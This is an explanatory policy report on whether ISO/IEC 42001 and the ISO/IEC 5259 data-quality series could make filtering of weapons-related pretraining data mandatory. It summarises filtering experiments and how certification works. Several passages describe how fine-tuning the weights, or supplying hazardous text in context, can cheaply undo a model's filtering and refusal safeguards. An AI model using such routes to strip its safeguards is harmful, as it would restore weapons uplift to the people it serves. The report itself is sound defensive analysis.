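# Using AI data governance and data quality standards to require the filtering of hazardous training data

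## What hazardous-data filtering is and how a standard creates a duty

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large collection of text, the corpus. Most of that text comes from the web, and a small part of it would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into computer systems. Hazardous-data filtering means removing such documents from the corpus before training.

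Some developers already filter hazardous training data voluntarily, and a technical standard is one way this could become a duty. Standards are published documents in which experts agree on how to make, measure or manage something, and several recent ones cover AI training data. Whether any of them could usefully require filtering depends on what filtering achieves and how standards become binding.

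### From the corpus to the filtered corpus

The main practical difficulty is that a modern corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, and a model good enough to judge each one well is too expensive to run on all of them. Developers therefore screen in stages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline for biology. Its first stage uses a blocklist of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). A simple program searches every document in the corpus for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the corpus, go straight into the training set.

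The rest go to a classifier, a small neural network that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which gives each document a probability of being hazardous. The developer discards every document that scores above a set threshold and trains the model on what remains, repeating a small part of it so that the total amount of training stays the same. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model.

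The threshold is where the difficult judgement lies. If the developer lowers it, more dangerous text goes, along with more ordinary biology and chemistry.

### What the experiments found

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and 550 billion tokens of training data. For the main pretraining stage they used the blocklist alone and dropped every document it caught, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier in only one version, on a smaller final batch of training data, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The headline figure therefore describes a blunt filter that must have removed a good deal of harmless biology.

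The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, where guessing should score 25%, so they removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on a harder version that hid the list of choices. They observed no loss in general knowledge outside biology or in common-sense reasoning.

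The result that drew the most attention was the filtered models' resistance to tampering. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue training it (fine-tuning), and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that the developer added after pretraining. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the earlier methods withstood.

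The AI developer Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, with a weaker effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chose one, and trained paired models with and without the flagged documents. Accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, but the drop in accuracy was under three points. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to remove. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

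Later experiments have mostly tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They use medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, because small models learn too little about weapons to measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering works better as models grow. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

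The newest result on language models makes filtering alone look less durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and then, at intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a filtered-only model to return to the level of an unfiltered one. Its general ability changed little, though its performance in biology fell somewhat. The filtered-only model recovered after a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. The two experiments are hard to compare, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to exam questions on a model nearly seven times larger. Still, measured resistance seems to depend heavily on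 the test used. Glarou and Jaggi's method needs the hazardous documents during training, so a rule that flatly banned their use would forbid it.

A stronger challenge comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of prose. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out viral proteins made these models worse on viruses but barely changed their performance on other proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for less than 80 dollars of computing. By the same calculation, they estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under 100 dollars for someone who already has suitable data.

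That last condition matters most. O'Brien and colleagues conceded that computing is cheap but argued that good data would be the bottleneck. WMDP's developers, for example, reported spending over 200,000 dollars on its tests and datasets. Maiwald and colleagues leave the cost of finding data out of their estimate, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Filtering probably gives more protection when the removed knowledge is scattered and takes an expert to assemble than when it is in an open database.

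All of these attacks require access to the weights. The main limit that O'Brien and colleagues report applies to any filtered model: it can still use a dangerous text missing from its training data if a user or search tool puts that text in its context. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented models from using the supplied text, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They add that a person who can find the text with a search tool gains little from the model. A filtering duty would therefore have to be combined with other safeguards, including controls on what a deployed model retrieves.

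Filtering is also more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular document. Filtering also limits flexibility. As *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out, a developer who wants a model with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and a version without it for the public must pay for two pretraining runs.

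### How a standard works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both independent, non-governmental bodies, publish most of the international standards that concern AI. Their brochure for policymakers explains that each has one member per country, with one vote regardless of the country's size, and that a member's position may differ from its government's. They work by consensus, so a clause on hazardous data would need broad agreement among members who may view the hazard differently. The *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report* (2023), from their joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, describes the committee's standards as voluntary on the whole. CEN-CENELEC, the pair of European standards bodies, likewise distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory legislation.

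The verb in each provision of a standard shows whether the provision is mandatory. Drafting guidance that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) makes available reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. An organisation that claims conformity must meet every applicable requirement but may disregard recommendations.

Whether text in a standard creates a requirement also depends on where it appears. Standards Norway's *Å skrive en standard* (2020), a set of training slides for drafters, separates normative text, which forms part of the requirements, from informative text, which only offers guidance. Forewords, notes, examples and bibliographies are informative. An annex can be either, depending on its label. A list of hazardous subjects in an informative annex would help a conscientious developer, but no developer would be required to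 follow it.

Certification is written confirmation by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard's requirements. ISO does not issue certificates itself; separate certification bodies do. National accreditation bodies confirm the competence of these firms, although ISO notes that each firm decides whether to seek accreditation. An auditor cannot certify against guidance alone. ANSI (2010) made this point about ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility that contains no requirements to audit. Likewise, if a standard only recommended filtering, an auditor could not fail a developer for ignoring the recommendation.

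Three kinds of standard bear on training data. A management system standard sets out how an organisation must plan, run and review its work, but not what its product must achieve. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI, and ISO (2021) requires all standards of this kind to use the same clause numbers and titles. A measurement standard, such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, defines properties of data and ways to measure them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, an organisation that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. These categories overlap, since a harmonised standard can also describe a management system.

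### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The simplest route is a contract in which the buyer makes conformity a condition of sale. Governments are large buyers, and ISO's *Brand new tools for public policy* (2014) gives guidance on citing standards in public procurement. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023) observes that some of its standards are mandatory in practice because governments require them in their own business and IT systems, even where no law cites them. A ministry buying a language model could likewise require the supplier to conform to a standard with a filtering clause.

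Certification adds commercial pressure, since a customer who cannot inspect a corpus may settle for a certificate. Management system certification covers how an organisation works. Product certification, as defined by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, whose role a successor body has since taken over), verifies that the product itself meets requirements in a contract, regulation or specification. A customer worried about what a model has learned would want product certification, but might easily mistake a management system certificate for it.

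Law can give a standard more force, to varying degrees. Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* distinguishes citing a standard as legally mandatory from citing it as an acceptable means of compliance, which leaves a company free to satisfy the law another way. In the United States, according to StandardsPortal, an agency may treat a standard as advisory, so a firm can follow it and still breach the general regulation. An agency may also decide not to regulate because voluntary compliance is good enough. European harmonised standards resemble New Zealand's "means of compliance". They are voluntary, but a company that departs from them must prove compliance on its own.

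### The four questions

These routes can give force only to what the text requires, and a sentence such as "the organisation shall filter hazardous data" requires very little. An enforceable requirement has to settle four questions.

1. **What counts as hazardous?** Developers use the same words for quite different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining filtering "for harmful content" and means personal data and sexual material, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. A developer could meet a vaguely worded clause that way without removing a line about weapons. A loose definition can also stretch too far. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit alignment methods, warns that filtering suppresses whatever information its operator deems unwanted. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by taking an existing test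 as their target, and said so.

2. **How is it measured?** A blocklist, a classifier and a token-by-token filter give different answers for the same corpus. Nor does a good score on a validation set settle the matter. In Anthropic's experiment the classifier with the best score on artificial test documents (0.96, where 1 is perfect) did not improve the filter when the team added it as a second stage, and hazardous knowledge came out slightly higher than with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ from the documents on which they had tested it.

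3. **How much may remain?** No filter catches everything, and the share of hazardous documents left in the corpus is the residual rate. A limit on it sounds objective, but an inspector can only estimate the rate with another imperfect detector. The same rate may also matter more for one model than another: Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still work well if the developer set a stricter threshold and the model had enough pretraining computation. Anthropic's team picked a threshold at which they saw no significant loss of useful ability. A standard would have to name such a point or leave each developer to choose.

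4. **Who checks?** Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything" about their pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly for fear of copyright claims. When O'Brien and colleagues looked at developers who had mentioned filtering in public, they found none that gave precise details of what it had removed, by what method, in what quantity or with what success. An outside auditor would need that information, and perhaps the removed documents too, which are the very texts that nobody wants in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and their models, and as a precaution kept back the dataset of filtered text.

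## ISO/IEC 42001: a management system in which the developer sets its own data criteria

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, in December 2023. India has since issued the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Several of its requirements concern training data, but none specifies which data a developer must keep out. A developer could conform whether it ran a strict filtering programme or recorded a reasoned decision against one.

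### Scope, risk and misuse

Clause 4.3 lets a developer decide what its management system covers, provided it considers its circumstances and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and writes the result down. A note in ISO's *Information technology* (2023), the original edition, adds that where the organisation belongs to a larger entity, "organisation" means only the part within the scope. A company could therefore include its chat service and leave out the team that pretrains the model. Clause 8.1 would still require it to control externally provided products and processes that matter to the system, which arguably include a model from another department, but an auditor would have much less to examine.

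The developer then sets its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks (clause 6.1.1) and a process for assessing risks against them (6.1.2). The process must identify risks, analyse their possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, assess their realistic likelihood where applicable, and rank them for treatment. Repeated assessments must be able to give consistent, valid and comparable results.

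Under these clauses, a developer can easily miss weapons uplift, the help a model gives someone trying to build a weapon. The developer must identify risks that bear on its AI objectives, which it chooses itself. It must also determine risks according to the system's domain and application, its intended use and the organisation's context, but the intended use of a general chatbot does not include making nerve agents. Annex C, which is informative rather than mandatory, suggests eleven objectives and seven sources of risk. The objectives include safety and the sources include data quality, but neither list mentions weapons.

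Clause 6.1.4 narrows the gap by requiring an AI system impact assessment, a documented study of a system's potential consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and the developer must consider the results in its risk assessment. This requirement is in the main body of the standard, so a developer cannot opt out of it, unlike the controls described below.

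Annex B's guidance recommends that the developer analyse how people could misuse its systems, and gives national security as an example of an area where societal impacts arise. Its examples of harm, however, are election interference, deepfakes, bias in criminal justice and unfair refusal of loans. ISO/IEC 42001 has no definition of its own for foreseeable misuse, so how much a developer must foresee is debatable. Still, the maker of a large language model would struggle to argue that weapons uplift is unforeseeable when other developers publish experiments on preventing it.

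### Risk treatment and the Statement of Applicability

Clause 6.1.3 sets out what a developer must do about a risk it won't accept. The developer selects treatment options and determines the controls (measures that maintain or modify a risk) they need. It then compares its list with Annex A, a catalogue of 38 reference controls, to check that it hasn't left out any necessary ones. If it needs controls that Annex A lacks, it adds its own. It must also consider the implementation guidance in Annex B, write a treatment plan, and get the designated managers to approve the plan and the remaining risks.

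The developer records these choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. For example, the developer may exclude a control because the risk assessment doesn't call for it, or because no law or other outside requirement does. A note to the definition adds that the Statement must reflect every identified risk and the controls that address it.

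The controls in Annex A bind a developer only after it has adopted them. Each is written as a "shall" sentence, but under the annex's opening text organisations need not use all of them. Annex B is labelled "normative", but almost all its provisions are "should" sentences, and an organisation doesn't have to explain in its Statement why it has ignored any of them.

None of the 38 controls in Annex A concerns removing hazardous content. A developer must give a reason for excluding a listed control, but one that has never considered filtering need not mention it in its Statement of Applicability. A developer that does filter will list the filter as an additional control. An outsider comparing the two Statements would see the filter in one and no explanation of its absence in the other.

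Outsiders might not see either of them. The developer must make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. A customer with bargaining power can ask for the Statement before signing a contract, but a member of the public probably can't get it.

### The five data controls

Five controls in Annex A deal with data. Their stated objective is for the organisation to understand the role and impacts of data in its AI systems.

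| Control | What an adopting developer must do | What the Annex B guidance adds | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.7.2 Data for development | Define, document and implement data management processes | Possible topics: privacy, security and safety threats, representativeness, accuracy | Which threats to manage |
| A.7.3 Acquisition | Determine and document how it acquires and selects data | Possible details: categories, quantity, sources, prior handling, rights | Which sources to accept |
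| A.7.4 Quality | Define and document quality requirements, and ensure the data meet them | Suitability for the intended purpose, and adjustment for bias | The quality requirements |
| A.7.5 Provenance | Define and document a process for recording where data come from and what happens to them | Possible contents of a record, and whether to verify it | How far to trace and verify |
| A.7.6 Preparation | Define and document the criteria for selecting preparation methods, and the methods | Common methods, such as cleaning, scaling and labelling | The criteria and the methods |

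A.7.4 is the only one of the five controls that requires the data themselves to meet a standard. A developer must ensure that its training data meet the quality requirements it has written, so a filtering rule could fit most naturally here.

ISO/IEC 5259, the series on measuring data quality, defines data quality as data meeting the organisation's own data requirements for a specific context. Even a single protocol for enhancing viruses is therefore a quality defect if the developer's requirements exclude such protocols. A developer whose requirements cover only duplicates, broken formatting and spam can keep every such protocol in its corpus and still have excellent data quality under this definition.

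The guidance on A.7.4 also seems to have been written for other kinds of system. It recommends defining, measuring and improving the quality of training data for supervised and semi-supervised learning, in which people have labelled some or all of the examples. Specialists usually call language model pretraining self-supervised, because the next word in the text serves as the label, so a developer could argue that the recommendation doesn't cover its corpus. The gap is probably an accident of drafting, and the control itself isn't limited to particular kinds of learning.

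Annex B's list of common preparation methods covers statistical exploration, cleaning (correcting entries and dealing with missing ones), filling in missing values, normalisation, scaling, labelling and encoding. These methods all make data easier to use, whereas a hazard filter removes accurate, well-formed documents because of what a model would learn from them. A developer could still treat the filter as a preparation method, since the list isn't exhaustive. A.7.6 would then require the developer to document its criteria for choosing that filter.

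Guidance elsewhere in Annex B comes closer to calling for filtering. For the control on responsible development processes (A.6.1.3), it recommends considering rules for training data, with "what data can be used" as an example. For the control on development objectives (A.6.1.2), it gives the example that an organisation that adopts fairness as an objective should build it into data acquisition, data conditioning, training and testing. If a developer instead adopted the prevention of weapons uplift as an objective, the same guidance would lead it to filter its corpus, or at least to consider doing so, but the choice of objective would still be the developer's.

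The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mapped the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 to its voluntary AI risk framework. NIST links all five data controls to sound testing and data selection, and some of them to security, privacy or transparency. Under the framework's outcome on evaluating safety risks, it lists the standard's risk assessment clause and its guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs, but none of the data controls.

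Schellman, a firm that audits companies against ISO standards, raises filtering in its guide to these controls, *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024). Its questions for A.7.4 include whether a company checks for data poisoning (manipulated data planted to make a model misbehave) and whether it is "filtering (the removal of unwanted data)". Annex B has no question about filtering. Schellman does not specify what counts as unwanted, so the company would still have to decide.

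### Operation and audit

The requirements become firmer once the system is running. The developer must implement the controls it chose, monitor their effectiveness and consider corrective action if they do not achieve their intended results (clause 8.1). It must also carry out its risk treatment plan, verify that the plan works, review any treatment that proves ineffective and update the plan accordingly (8.3).

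This could matter a good deal for filtering, where a method can test well and fail in practice, as one of Anthropic's classifiers did. A developer that chose a classifier on its test score alone, without checking the trained model, would have weak evidence of effectiveness. However, the standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a filter that achieves only a small reduction is effective if that is what the developer planned.

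The developer must also decide what to measure and how, run internal audits at planned intervals, and have top management review the system. None of this requires an outside auditor. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* explains that certification arrangements are outside the scope of ISO/IEC 42001, and that an organisation may simply adopt the standard for its own purposes.

If a developer does want a certificate, a separate standard governs the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It is meant to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems (ISO, 2025).

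Most of the standard covers auditors' competence, the audit process and how long an audit should take. A shorter clause on conflicts of interest bars a certification body from consulting for the clients it certifies on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The body also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or recommend specific solutions for their AI systems or processes, although it can point out opportunities for improvement in general terms. An auditor can therefore report that a developer has identified a serious risk and done nothing about it, but cannot recommend a two-stage filter and a stricter threshold to treat that risk.

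These rules rightly prevent a certifier from auditing its own work. But they also prevent an auditor who knows a great deal about filtering from advising the developer on how to fill the gap in the standard, so the technical criteria have to come from the developer or from a published requirement.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to hold insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note, this is not product liability cover and applies only to damage from breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001. So it isn't designed for the harm a model might do by helping someone make a pathogen.

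### Two developers with different answers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, pretrain language models of similar size on similar web text. Both apply for ISO/IEC 42001 certification that covers pretraining.

In its impact assessment, Alder identifies biological weapons uplift as a foreseeable misuse, and in its risk assessment it rates the risk unacceptable. It adds a filtering control, a blocklist followed by a classifier, much like the pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*. Under A.7.4, it writes a requirement that no document scoring above a set threshold may enter the corpus.

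An auditor could raise several findings against Alder:

- It skipped the filter for a late batch of data, or its logs show documents above the threshold in the corpus.
- It has no written reason for preferring this classifier to another.
- The designated manager never approved the remaining risk.
- It has no evidence that the filter achieved the result it planned.

The auditor could not raise a finding just because the threshold was lenient or the blocklist missed a whole class of pathogens. Either would have to contradict Alder's own documents, such as a risk assessment that named that class.

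Birch doesn't filter. What an auditor could find depends on how it reached that position.

If Birch never considered misuse, it has failed a direct requirement of clause 6.1.4. This is the easiest finding to make, and Birch can correct it by doing the assessment, without having to change the corpus.

Birch may instead have considered weapons uplift and judged the risk acceptable, perhaps because its model is small or because the same information can be found by searching the web. An auditor can check that Birch had risk criteria, applied them consistently and had a manager approve the remaining risk. It is less clear whether the auditor can go further. The words "valid" and "realistic" in clause 6.1.2 allow an auditor to challenge an assessment that ignores obvious evidence. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no acceptable level of uplift, and an auditor without expertise in biosecurity would probably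 hesitate to overrule the client's judgement. ISO/IEC 42006 lets audit teams use outside technical experts, but this would help only if the team thought to bring one in.

Or Birch may agree that the risk is unacceptable and treat it some other way, for instance by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how customers use it. This could be a reasonable choice if Birch keeps the model's weights private. If it releases them, users could undo the refusal training by fine-tuning, and an auditor could ask how Birch verified that the treatment works. But Birch itself would have planned the verification, and if it planned to test only the model as released, the auditor would have to argue that this was inadequate.

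So a certification body could certify both companies, provided each had followed its own documents. Alder does more about the hazard but would face more possible audit findings, because it has written down more rules that it could break. A cautious compliance officer at Alder might suggest replacing the numerical threshold with a promise to take "appropriate measures", which is much harder to violate.

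The result would change if a law or contract required filtering, because Birch could no longer justify its position by pointing to the absence of an outside requirement. Clause 4.2 requires an organisation to determine what its interested parties require and which of those requirements its management system will address, and its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. Suppose a ministry buys Birch's model under a contract that specifies which subjects to exclude and how to test for them. Birch would need to bring those terms into its management system or explain how it met them elsewhere, and an auditor would have specific terms to check.

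Companies that build on someone else's model could apply similar pressure. Annex A has a control on suppliers, and the guidance for it covers bought-in datasets and models. The guidance recommends that an organisation require corrective action from a supplier whose component could affect people or societies in ways that conflict with the organisation's own responsible approach. A hospital software firm could in principle use this to press Birch about its training data, though a small customer is unlikely to have much influence over a large developer.

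### What a certificate shows, and what could be added

Some frontier developers have sought certification, including Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate concerns a company's management system, and a company can obtain one without filtering hazardous data or treating it in any other particular way. Whether a company has a certificate is therefore not evidence of whether it filters. To learn anything about filtering, a customer would need the certificate's scope, the Statement of Applicability and the data quality requirements written under A.7.4.

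The wording of ISO's *Information technology* (2023) has not changed since publication. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved a European edition without modification in March 2026, and the national standards organisations of 34 countries had to adopt it by September 2026. European adoption gives the text wider official status but adds nothing on hazardous data, and does not by itself make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

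Standards bodies could write a specialised extension instead of revising the whole of ISO/IEC 42001, as they did for privacy. The edition of ISO/IEC 27701 that ISO/IEC 42001 cites extends ISO/IEC 27001, the management system standard for information security, to cover personal information. An organisation could therefore keep its general security system and add requirements for personal information. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 already recommends considering the controls in ISO/IEC 27701 where an AI system processes personal data and the organisation must preserve privacy. Annex D also suggests combining ISO/IEC 42001 with sector standards such as ISO 22000 for food and ISO 13485 for medical devices.

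The bibliography of ISO/IEC 42001 has 29 entries, and none deals with dangerous knowledge in training data. Someone would have to write a standard on that subject before ISO/IEC 42001 could refer to it in the same way.

The simplest version would add one control to the catalogue, requiring the developer to document its criteria for hazardous content in training data and remove what meets them. If that control followed the rules of Annex A, Birch could still exclude it, but would have to write down why and have a manager approve the remaining risk. This modest gain might be the most that a consensus of national members would accept at first. To make filtering compulsory, the extension would need a requirement in its main clauses, worded so that a developer could not exclude it. The drafters would then have to settle what counts as hazardous, how to measure it and how much may remain, which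 ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each developer.

### Is this only paperwork?

Critics of process standards object that certifiers check documents rather than the product, where the danger lies. This objection applies to ISO/IEC 42001, because an auditor could confirm that Birch has a complete set of policies, minutes and approvals even if its model can explain how to culture a pathogen.

A recorded choice can still be audited and enforced. Without a management system, a developer can change how it describes its filter whenever that is convenient. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder has a written threshold, a record of its data preparation methods and a named person or body that accepted the remaining risk. If it quietly stopped filtering to meet a launch date, it would no longer be following its own documents, and an auditor could question or withhold the certificate for that reason. The records would also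 be useful to a regulator, or to a court deciding whether a public claim about filtering was true.

Process standards also suit a technique that is still changing. A product rule written in 2025 might have required developers to delete flagged documents entirely, which would have ruled out the method that Glarou and Jaggi published the following year. Alder could switch to that method by revising its own documentation, whereas a standards committee would have had to amend the product rule.

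Each argument is right about one of the companies. Alder made a written commitment, which can be enforced against it. Birch's records would show only that it had decided not to filter and who approved the decision. Those records could help investigators establish who knew what after an accident, but they would do little to prevent one. For hazardous data, then, the objection seems stronger than the reply, at least while the developer sets the criteria.

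The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 notes that a product certification scheme can include management system certification and reuse its results to avoid duplicate testing. A scheme for language models could rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for records and regular audits, and add its own tests of the corpus or the trained model, using criteria from outside ISO/IEC 42001. Europe has taken a partial step with EN 18286, a quality management standard written for the AI Act that requires providers to address data filtration, among other things.

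## ISO/IEC 5259: measuring data quality, and whether hazard can be a measure

A developer that writes data quality requirements under ISO/IEC 42001 would naturally turn to the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, to check its corpus against them. The series contains dozens of measures, but none counts hazardous documents. A developer could add one, since Part 2 allows organisations to extend its data quality model. The formula would be short, but getting a reliable number to put into it is much harder. Hazardous documents are so rare that an auditor could read several thousand documents and find none, even if the filter had missed a fifth of the hazardous ones.

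### The six parts of the series

Natale (2024), in *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists six parts:

| Part | Subject | What it offers a developer that filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview, terminology and examples | Shared vocabulary |
| 2 | Data quality measures | Named characteristics of data, with formulas |
| 3 | Management requirements and guidelines | Requirements for a process to manage data quality |
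| 4 | Process framework | Guidance on acquiring, preparing, labelling and using data |
| 5 | Governance framework | A framework for overseeing data quality |
| 6 | Visualisation framework | Ways to display data quality (a committee draft in December 2024) |

A company that wanted a certificate would use Part 3, which sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving data quality. SGS, an inspection and certification company that offers a service for Part 3, points out that this part does not define detailed processes, methods or measurements. A certificate would show that a company manages data quality, but not which measures it used or how its data scored.

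Part 2 provides the measures, but users set their own targets. Its scope covers organisations "who want to achieve their data quality objectives", so a developer decides for itself whether a score of 0.9 is good enough. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers in the discussion of ISO/IEC 42001, could therefore both hold a Part 3 certificate, even though only Alder filters out hazardous data.

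Part 4 suits language models better than the guidance on A.7.4 in ISO/IEC 42001, which mentions only supervised and semi-supervised learning. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) also includes unsupervised learning in Part 4's scope. Unsupervised learning uses unlabelled data, so a corpus of web text fits fairly well. But Part 4 gives guidance on process and does not specify which documents belong in the corpus.

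CEN approved Part 2 as a European standard in May 2025 without changes, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Sweden's standards institute, SIS, lists Part 3 as a valid national edition too. Natale, a member of the European committee on AI standards, called the existing standards complementary and voluntary, and distinguished them from the harmonised standards that the committee was still writing for the EU AI Act.

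### What Part 2 measures

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), the final draft of Part 2, sorts 23 data quality characteristics into four groups:

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Inherent (properties of the data themselves) | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
| Inherent and system-dependent | Accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
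| System-dependent (depending on the computer system that holds the data) | Availability, portability, recoverability |
| Additional | Auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness |

The first three groups come from ISO/IEC 25012, a general data quality model from 2008. ISO/IEC 5259 leaves out one of that model's characteristics, confidentiality. Confidentiality is a poor fit for dangerous content because the older standards measure it by, for example, how much of the data an organisation encrypts. Encryption controls who can read a document and has no bearing on whether the document belongs in a training set.

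Most of the measures share one form. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, went through every measure in ISO/IEC 5259 and its predecessor ISO/IEC 25024 that applies to the data themselves, and turned 20 of them into software. They write the common form as:

X = A / B

B is the number of elements a requirement applies to, and A is the number of those elements that meet it.

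- **Syntactic accuracy** = data items with syntactically accurate values / data items that need them. "Syntactically accurate" means roughly that a value has an allowed form, as a real calendar date does. If 9,800 out of 10,000 date fields hold real dates, the score is 0.98.
- **Record completeness** = records with no empty fields / all records.
- **Value occurrence completeness** = expected occurrences of a value that are present / all expected occurrences. If a table should contain 500 patients from each of two hospitals and has only 400 from one of them, that hospital scores 0.8.

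For a few measures, lower is better and zero is the best result. ISO usually calls these "risk of" something. Risk of inaccuracy, for instance, rises with the number of outliers, which are values implausibly far from the rest. A measure that falls as the data improve would therefore have precedent.

Jung and colleagues report that organisations hardly use these measures because the standards don't specify how to apply them. The formula for syntactic accuracy counts accurate values but doesn't define how to recognise one. They write that this "simply moves the problem to another level without solving it". A hazard measure would have the same weakness, and it would probably be worse, because people disagree far more about which knowledge is dangerous than about what a valid date looks like.

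The measures also suit tables better than web text. Part 2 covers documents, but many of its formulas count rows, columns and empty fields. The balance measures that Jung and colleagues list cover image properties such as brightness and resolution. If a developer treats each web page as one field in a table, record completeness will be perfect as long as no page is blank, so a perfect score gives little information about the corpus.

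### Why a nerve agent recipe scores well

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on data for vehicle systems, summarizes the series' definition of data quality as fitness for use. This definition suits the problems the drafters had in mind, such as wrong labels, missing values and stale records. These make a model worse at its job, and removing or correcting them improves it.

A document that gives a correct synthesis route for a nerve agent can score well on data quality. It is accurate because its quantities and temperatures are right, and its source is credible if it came from a university laboratory. Exact figures count towards precision, and clear instructions count towards understandability. A copy with the wrong temperatures would score lower on accuracy and would also be much less dangerous. Documents of this kind therefore tend to score higher the more dangerous they are.

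Relevance is easier to use as a reason for excluding hazardous data when a model has a narrow purpose. Japan AISI's *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), which draws on the ISO/IEC standards, explains relevance as data fitting their intended use, and gives off-scope records as an example of what to avoid. The developer of a customer service chatbot could reasonably call weapons chemistry off-scope. This is harder for the developer of a general-purpose language model that is meant to answer questions about chemistry, medicine and history, because a paper on how nerve agents act on the body helps with all three. The developer could still define the intended use narrowly enough to exclude synthesis routes, but the reason would be a judgement about harm rather than relevance.

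Removing data can lower a dataset's completeness scores, though less than one might expect, because most completeness measures look for empty fields. When Jung and colleagues blanked out half the records in a test table, all the completeness scores fell sharply. But a filter deletes the whole document and leaves no empty field, so record completeness would not change.

Value occurrence completeness is the exception, because it compares the data with what they are expected to contain. Suppose a developer labels its documents by topic and expects two million on toxicology. A filter that removes 300,000 of them would cut the score for that topic from 1 to 0.85. The developer could avoid this by setting its expectations after deciding what to exclude. Filtering could also lower representativeness, since a filtered corpus resembles the web a little less than an unfiltered one.

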